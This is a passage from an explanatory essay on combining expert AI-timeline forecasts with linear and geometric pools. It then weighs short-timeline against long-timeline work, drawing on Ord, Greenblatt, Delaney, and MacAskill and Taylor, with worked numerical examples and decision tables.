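Epoch AI used a linear pool for the models, because each started from different assumptions and its weight could represent the chance that those assumptions were right. It used the geometric mean of odds for the people, who had already considered many kinds of evidence. The choice of rule made little difference to the people's medium-term forecasts. Both rules give a 57% chance of arrival by 2050 when the weights are the same.

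The weights mattered much more for the models than for the people. Using the weights of the staff member who most favoured biological anchors would have given about a 41% chance of arrival by 2050, while using those of the one who least favoured it would have given about 16%. The five people's forecasts for 2050 were all between 40% and 63%, so no set of weights could have moved the combined figure outside that range. A person with little time to think about weights should therefore spend it on the forecasts that are furthest apart.

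Some choices affected the result before anyone assigned a weight. Epoch AI left out forecasts with less detailed explanations, including Kokotajlo's, which in effect gave them no weight. The weights on the models also had to add up to 100%, which left no room for the possibility that all five were wrong. Cotra's personal forecast used an updated version of the biological anchors model, so anyone who combined the two pools would have counted some of the same reasoning twice.

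### The case for broad timelines

In the essay for Forethought, Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts should leave most people with a broad distribution over timelines, rather than one concentrated on short or long timelines. Someone with a narrow range would have to believe that equally capable people seldom see the question more clearly than they do, but Ord reasons that this happens half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence and rules of thumb. Many of the experts have broad distributions themselves.

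Ord suggests that mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil is a reasonable choice. If we model each forecast as a lognormal curve with a standard deviation of 1, an equal mixture has a median of 13 years, or about 2036, and an 80% interval from about 2 to 76 years. That is similar to Ord's own forecast for transformative AI, which has a median of 2038.

A mixture has to be updated when the experts change their forecasts. By November 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence within about a year, and Erdil's median for full automation was 14 years away. With the same kind of curve for each, an equal mixture has a median of just under four years and an 80% interval from about five months to 33 years. That interval is still extremely broad, but the median falls in 2030, five or six years earlier than the 2023 mixture's.

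In a comment on Ord's essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed that distributions should be wide but defended a forecast on the short side. Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research and development about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five, and said that deferring to other experts didn't move these dates much later. It widened the distribution a bit and also raised the chance of very early arrival, because some of those experts expect AI even sooner. Greenblatt thought there were good arguments for short timelines but admitted that they were not clear-cut and that there was no consensus.

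Greenblatt usually publishes probabilities close to those he would give without deferring to other forecasters, to avoid starting a cascade. Suppose three forecasters would say 70%, 30% and 30% on their own evidence. The first publishes 70%. The second gives that number half the weight and publishes 50%. The third gives half the weight to the average of the first two and publishes 45%. A reader who averages the published numbers gets 55%, but the forecasters' independent estimates average 43%. Deference is common among AI forecasters. For example, Cotra has reported deferring heavily to Greenblatt and other engineers at METR and Redwood Research because of their hands-on experience with leading AI systems.

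### Can breadth be an excuse?

A person can adopt a broad distribution without judging the evidence, but breadth alone doesn't determine how likely AGI is within five years. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. A lognormal curve with the same relative width gives a 50% chance of arrival within five years if its median is 5 years, but only about 10% if its median is 30. Choosing between these medians requires judging the evidence. Kelly's objection applies too, since mixing several experts' views doesn't correct a mistake they all made.

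Ord partly answers this question by warning against treating uncertainty as permission to believe whichever plausible timeline one likes. He compares this to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that a nearby volcano will erupt. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he also said that whether AI will drive its own improvement depends partly on whether progress mostly needs many small refinements or rare creative ideas. He thought the models of the time might manage the refinements but had not yet shown that they could produce the creative ideas, though new results could change that judgement.

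Mixing also limits the damage from relying on the wrong group, though the mixed forecast never does quite as well as the right group's. A linear pool with half the weight on each group gives every event at least half the probability that the better group gave it. Someone who relied only on Group L would give arrival within five years a probability of 8%, less than an eighth of Group S's 70%.

One way to check whether someone is mixing forecasts because of the evidence or to avoid taking a position is to ask what would change their weights. If a reader starts with equal weights and then sees a result three times as likely under Group S's theory as under the other group's, the weight on Group S should rise to 75%, and the five-year chance from 39% to 54%. If the reader stays at 39% whatever the results, the wide range of their forecast isn't based on evidence. Someone who can't name any result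 that would change their weights should probably spend more time on the arguments before combining the forecasts.

### A worked procedure

Suppose a reader who isn't an AI specialist collects 12 forecasts of AGI and wants to combine them into one probability. The numbers below are invented, but each step shows a judgement a real reader would have to make.

1. **Fix the question.** The reader writes down a definition of AGI, asks for the chance of arrival within five years assuming no deliberate slowdown, and puts all 12 forecasts on that basis.
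2. **State a view before deferring.** After reading the main arguments on both sides, the reader writes down 25%. Doing this first prevents the experts' numbers from quietly replacing the reader's own judgement.
3. **Group the forecasters by model.** Nine expect AI research to speed itself up, and three expect bottlenecks to keep progress gradual. They have the same curves as Groups S and L.
4. **Discount for dependence.** The nine work closely together, so the reader guesses that their errors have a correlation of 0.8. For the other three, the guess is 0.5. The groups are then equivalent to 1.2 and 1.5 independent forecasters, which puts 45% of the weight on Group S instead of the 75% that a headcount would give. A reader with no idea of the correlations could start at 50%.
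5. **Adjust for the record.** Test results have favoured Group S, but the years without AGI count against it. The reader judges that the record as a whole favours Group S by 1.5 to 1, which raises its weight to 55%.
6. **Pool.** The groups have different theories, so the reader uses a linear pool, which gives 42%. The reader then gives the initial view of 25% a fifth of the weight, since it came partly from reading the same people, and ends at 39%.
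7. **Vary the weights.** The reader repeats the calculation with other reasonable guesses. With correlations from 0.5 to 0.9 for Group S and 0.2 to 0.8 for Group L, and a record favouring Group S by between 1 to 1 and 3 to 1, the weight on Group S runs from 34% to 82%. The final answer runs from 28% to 52%.

A table of the pooled forecast at several weights makes the last step easier. This one leaves out the reader's own view:

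| Weight on Group S | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 37% | 59% | 15 |
| 40% | 33% | 50% | 69% | 10 |
| 60% | 45% | 63% | 78% | 6 |
| 80% | 57% | 76% | 88% | 4 |

Moving ten points of weight to Group S raises the five-year chance by about six points. If a reader can't decide between weights of 40% and 60%, the resulting chances differ by only about 12 points. Because the linear pool changes in proportion to the weight, a reader who finds both weights equally plausible can use 50%.

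Reversing the calculation shows whether more precision is worth the effort. If a decision depends on whether the probability is above some threshold p, the weight on Group S at which the decision changes is

w = (p − P_L) / (P_S − P_L),

where P_S and P_L are the two groups' probabilities. For a five-year threshold of 10%, the answer is about 3%. Anyone who takes Group S at all seriously is above that, so there is no need to refine the weights. For a threshold of 50%, the answer is 68%, which is inside the reader's range of 34% to 82%. In that case it's worth going back to the guesses about correlations and track records, because they could change the decision.

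## What should be decided while the groups still disagree?

A timeline gives the chance that AI arrives in each period, but a planner also needs to know how much an action would achieve in each case. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor call this second quantity "leverage". Multiplying the two for each period and adding up the results gives the action's expected value:

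V = Σ pᵢvᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that AI arrives in period i, and vᵢ is the difference the action would make if it did. The product pᵢvᵢ is the period's decision weight.

### Why the median is a bad target

Planning for the median date keeps one term of this sum and ignores the others. Ord's division of Kokotajlo's curve by US presidential term, in the essay for Forethought, shows how this can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a government office can afford either an emergency plan, which will go out of date, or a training programme for officials, which takes years to produce results. The probabilities below are Ord's, and the benefits are invented:

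| AI arrives during | Probability | Benefit of emergency plan | Benefit of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current term | 28% | 10 | 0 |
| The next term | 35% | 6 | 4 |
| The term after that | 13% | 3 | 12 |
| Any later term | 24% | 1 | 15 |
| **Expected benefit** | | **5.5** | **6.6** |

The median, 2030, falls in the next term, when the emergency plan is better by 6 to 4. Over the whole curve, the training programme is better, because 37% of the probability lies beyond the next term, when training does the most good. Kokotajlo now expects AI sooner. With chances of 60%, 25%, 5% and 10%, the emergency plan would be better by 7.8 to 3.1.

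### A slow project and a quick one

The five-year research programme that is useful only if it finishes before AGI arrives has a 30% chance of doing so on Group S's forecast and 92% on Group L's. Suppose this slow project is worth 100 points if it finishes in time. A rival project takes one year and is worth 50. Its chance of finishing in time is 86% for Group S and almost 100% for Group L. With a weight of w on Group S, the expected values are

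slow project: 100 × (0.92 − 0.61w)

quick project: 50 × (1.00 − 0.13w).

At equal weights, the slow project is worth 61 points and the quick one 47. The two are level when w is about 77%, so only someone who puts more weight than that on Group S should choose the quick project. The switching point depends heavily on what the quick project is worth:

| Value of the quick project (slow project = 100) | Choose it if the weight on Group S is above |
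|---|---|
| 35 or less | Never |
| 50 | 77% |
| 60 | 60% |
| 75 | 33% |
| 92 or more | Always |

Even someone who fully accepts Group S's forecast should choose the slow project if it would be worth about three times as much as the quick one. Judging whether one project is three times as good as another is often easier than deciding between weights of 40% and 60%, so someone choosing between projects may do better to study the projects than the timelines.

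Ord applies similar reasoning to writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real impact. A one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years leaves the book with 80% of the value it would otherwise have, so Ord no longer thinks it is too late to write another. On Group S's forecast, the book would keep only 30%. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for timelines, because people's best options are often several times better than their second best.

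### The case for emphasising early dates

Greenblatt accepts broad timelines but thinks most people should still focus on short ones. Kokotajlo, writing as kokotajlod (2020), had earlier given a possible reason to put more weight on short timelines than their probability alone would justify. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, he suggested that AI safety might be more neglected if timelines are short, which would make each person's work more valuable. He was very unsure how this balanced against other considerations.

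The argument from neglect is partly arithmetic. Suppose a field has 100 people, and AGI is equally likely to arrive in five years or ten. If half the field prepares for each date, and everyone turns to the later date once the earlier one has passed, the early case gets 250 person-years of preparation and the late case gets 750. Both cases get 500 only if everyone prepares for the early date first. The field will probably also grow, which makes the early case even more neglected.

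Early arrival may also be more dangerous. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, points out that if someone thinks a catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the risk probably comes from unusually short timelines. Suppose the risk is 30% if AGI arrives within five years and 5% if it arrives later. In the equal pool of Groups S and L, early arrival has a 39% chance but accounts for about 79% of the total risk.

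However, people can't necessarily reduce a large risk. Delaney notes that someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely might reasonably concentrate on longer timelines, where success is more likely. If a programme could cut the risk by one percentage point in the early case and five in the late case, the late case would get about eight times the decision weight.

Greenblatt also argues that plans for the near future are easier to target, because less will have changed. A researcher preparing for 2028 can guess which companies will matter and roughly how their systems will work. This is harder for 2035. Ord notes that there were no large language models nine years before 2026, and that the leading AI companies could be different by 2035. Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI takes longer, and thinks work aimed at long timelines transfers less well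 to short ones.

### The case for slower work

Ord's main reply is that some of the most valuable work grows for years before it has much effect. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. AI governance was an unfamiliar idea when Allan Dafoe described it to Ord about ten years ago, and now has hundreds of practitioners. Many new organisations and fields never grow like this, so a planner should multiply the potential benefit by the chance of achieving it.

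MacAskill and Taylor add that money, staff and knowledge can compound. They estimate that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs a lot of AI safety work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But governments and other funders would probably be spending more by then too, so each extra person or dollar might achieve less.

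Their less familiar argument is that preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is worth more if the future afterwards would be good. The value of such work is therefore

(reduction in takeover risk) × (value of the future without a takeover).

To estimate the second factor, each of them multiplied four probabilities. These were the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures such as locking in bad values too early. They did this for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research:

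| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both gave 2035 the highest value. They thought a very early date would make it easier for a few people to seize power, and a late one would give authoritarian governments more influence. Taylor's estimates are three to five times MacAskill's, but a factor that affects every date equally doesn't change how the dates compare. On Taylor's numbers, someone should focus on 2027 if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in that case than in the 2035 case. On MacAskill's numbers, the threshold is 54%.

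These thresholds don't account for how likely each date is. Someone who thinks automation is twice as likely around 2027 as around 2035 has more reason to focus on the early date, even if they could reduce the risk only 65–77% as much in that case. MacAskill and Taylor also say they could easily have reached a different ranking with a slightly different model or on a different day.

### Weighing the two cases

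MacAskill and Taylor conclude that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now should favour shorter timelines. They think funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because if AI arrives soon, there will be too few trained people to make good use of tens of billions of dollars. For work on improving the future once people have avoided a takeover, they tentatively suggest dates around 2045.

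Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on short timelines somewhat stronger and suggests acting on the 30th percentile of one's timeline. In an equal pool of Groups S and L, the 30th percentile is about 3.5 years and the median is 7.7. This is a simple way to favor short timelines, but it replaces the whole distribution with one date. Delaney acknowledges that, in theory, people should weigh their impact across all timelines.

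How much to favor early-timeline work depends heavily on whether Greenblatt is right about how well work transfers. If work for early dates is nearly as useful later, prioritizing it has little downside. MacAskill and Taylor agree that such work builds a research community that can move on to other problems, but they think postponing all long-timeline work would have drawbacks. Ord worries about habits that transfer badly, such as compromising one's values to please whoever currently runs governments and AI companies, or making claims that will discredit AI safety if nothing dramatic happens soon.

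Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival, but that people already working on AI safety may be betting on it rather than just hedging against it. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everyone's work at once. Delaney suggests measuring how the field divides its effort between short and long timelines, which would help settle this part of the dispute.

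### How far to lean

A simple model shows where hedging ends and betting begins. Suppose each doubling of the effort spent on a case adds the same benefit, aᵢ, if that case occurs. The best division of a fixed budget makes the last dollar equally useful in every case. Since the expected benefit of an extra dollar is proportional to pᵢaᵢ/xᵢ, where xᵢ is the share of the budget spent on case i, the best shares are

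xᵢ = pᵢaᵢ / Σ pⱼaⱼ.

On the equal pool, 39% of the budget should go to the early case, arrival within five years, if effort is equally effective in the early and late cases. The share rises to 56% if effort is twice as effective in the early case, and falls to 24% if it is twice as effective in the late case. Spending 80% on the early case would make sense only if effort were about six times as effective there as in the late case, and anyone who supports that split should be able to explain where the factor of six comes from.

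This division applies to a whole field or a large funder. Individuals usually do better by specialising, and two people with the same timeline can reasonably choose different work. Delaney recommends that staff at leading AI companies and people in key government jobs concentrate on very short timelines, and that high-school students concentrate on longer ones. A new graduate has much less influence today than a senior official, but may have far more in ten years. In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Todd described scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline.

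The best mix also changes over time. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord recommended that people trying to reduce existential risks spend more of the next decade setting the direction of the work, improving their own skills and helping the field grow. That decade is over. Growth is most useful when there is plenty of time left to benefit from it, so people who have since moved to shorter timelines have a reason to do more direct work now.

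### What waiting costs

Waiting for better evidence before making a choice that is hard to reverse may mean waiting too long. Ord warns that the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is almost here, when there will be time for only the crudest responses.

Suppose someone gives Groups S and L equal weight and could learn in a year which group is right. If they waited, they would choose the quick project if Group S was right and the slow one if Group L was right. But either project would start a year late and be less likely to finish in time, so waiting is worth 60.7 points, slightly less than the 61.1 for starting the slow project today. Real evidence will be much weaker than this, which makes waiting even less worthwhile.

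Waiting is worse when the precaution is against AGI arriving early. If a precaution takes a year to prepare and work starts today, it would be ready in time in about 82% of the cases in which AGI arrives within five years. If work starts two years from now, it would be ready in only 32% of them.

People can often do something useful while they wait. Suppose one person does both projects in turn. Doing the quick one first is worth 103 points in total, and doing the slow one first is worth 89, because a one-year delay lowers the value of the slow project by less than five points, while a five-year delay lowers the value of the quick one by about 18. Delaney argues that it is easier to switch from a plan for short timelines to one for long timelines than the reverse, because if AI takes longer there will be time to switch. The exception is work such as building a community, which nobody can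 rush at the end. The order would also matter less if the chance to do the slow project, such as a place on a doctoral programme, would be gone in a year.

Governments can keep their options open by preparing measures before they need them. For example, a government could draft emergency rules for AI companies now, train inspectors, and decide which test results would bring the rules into force. This costs much less than imposing the rules today, and the government would not have to start from nothing if the evidence changed as quickly as it did in November 2026.

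### Acting without agreement

A precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of B if AI arrives early is worth taking when the probability of early arrival is above C/B. A precaution that costs a twentieth of the loss is therefore worth taking at both Erdil's odds of about 20% and Kokotajlo's of over 50%, while one that costs a third of the loss is worth taking only at Kokotajlo's.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that either probability calls for a serious plan. In the discussion with Patel, they also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty. Better relations could be valuable on long timelines too, since MacAskill and Taylor think China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead in AI by 2045. Erdil and Kokotajlo did not agree on pausing AI development, because Erdil thinks it is too early for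 a pause.
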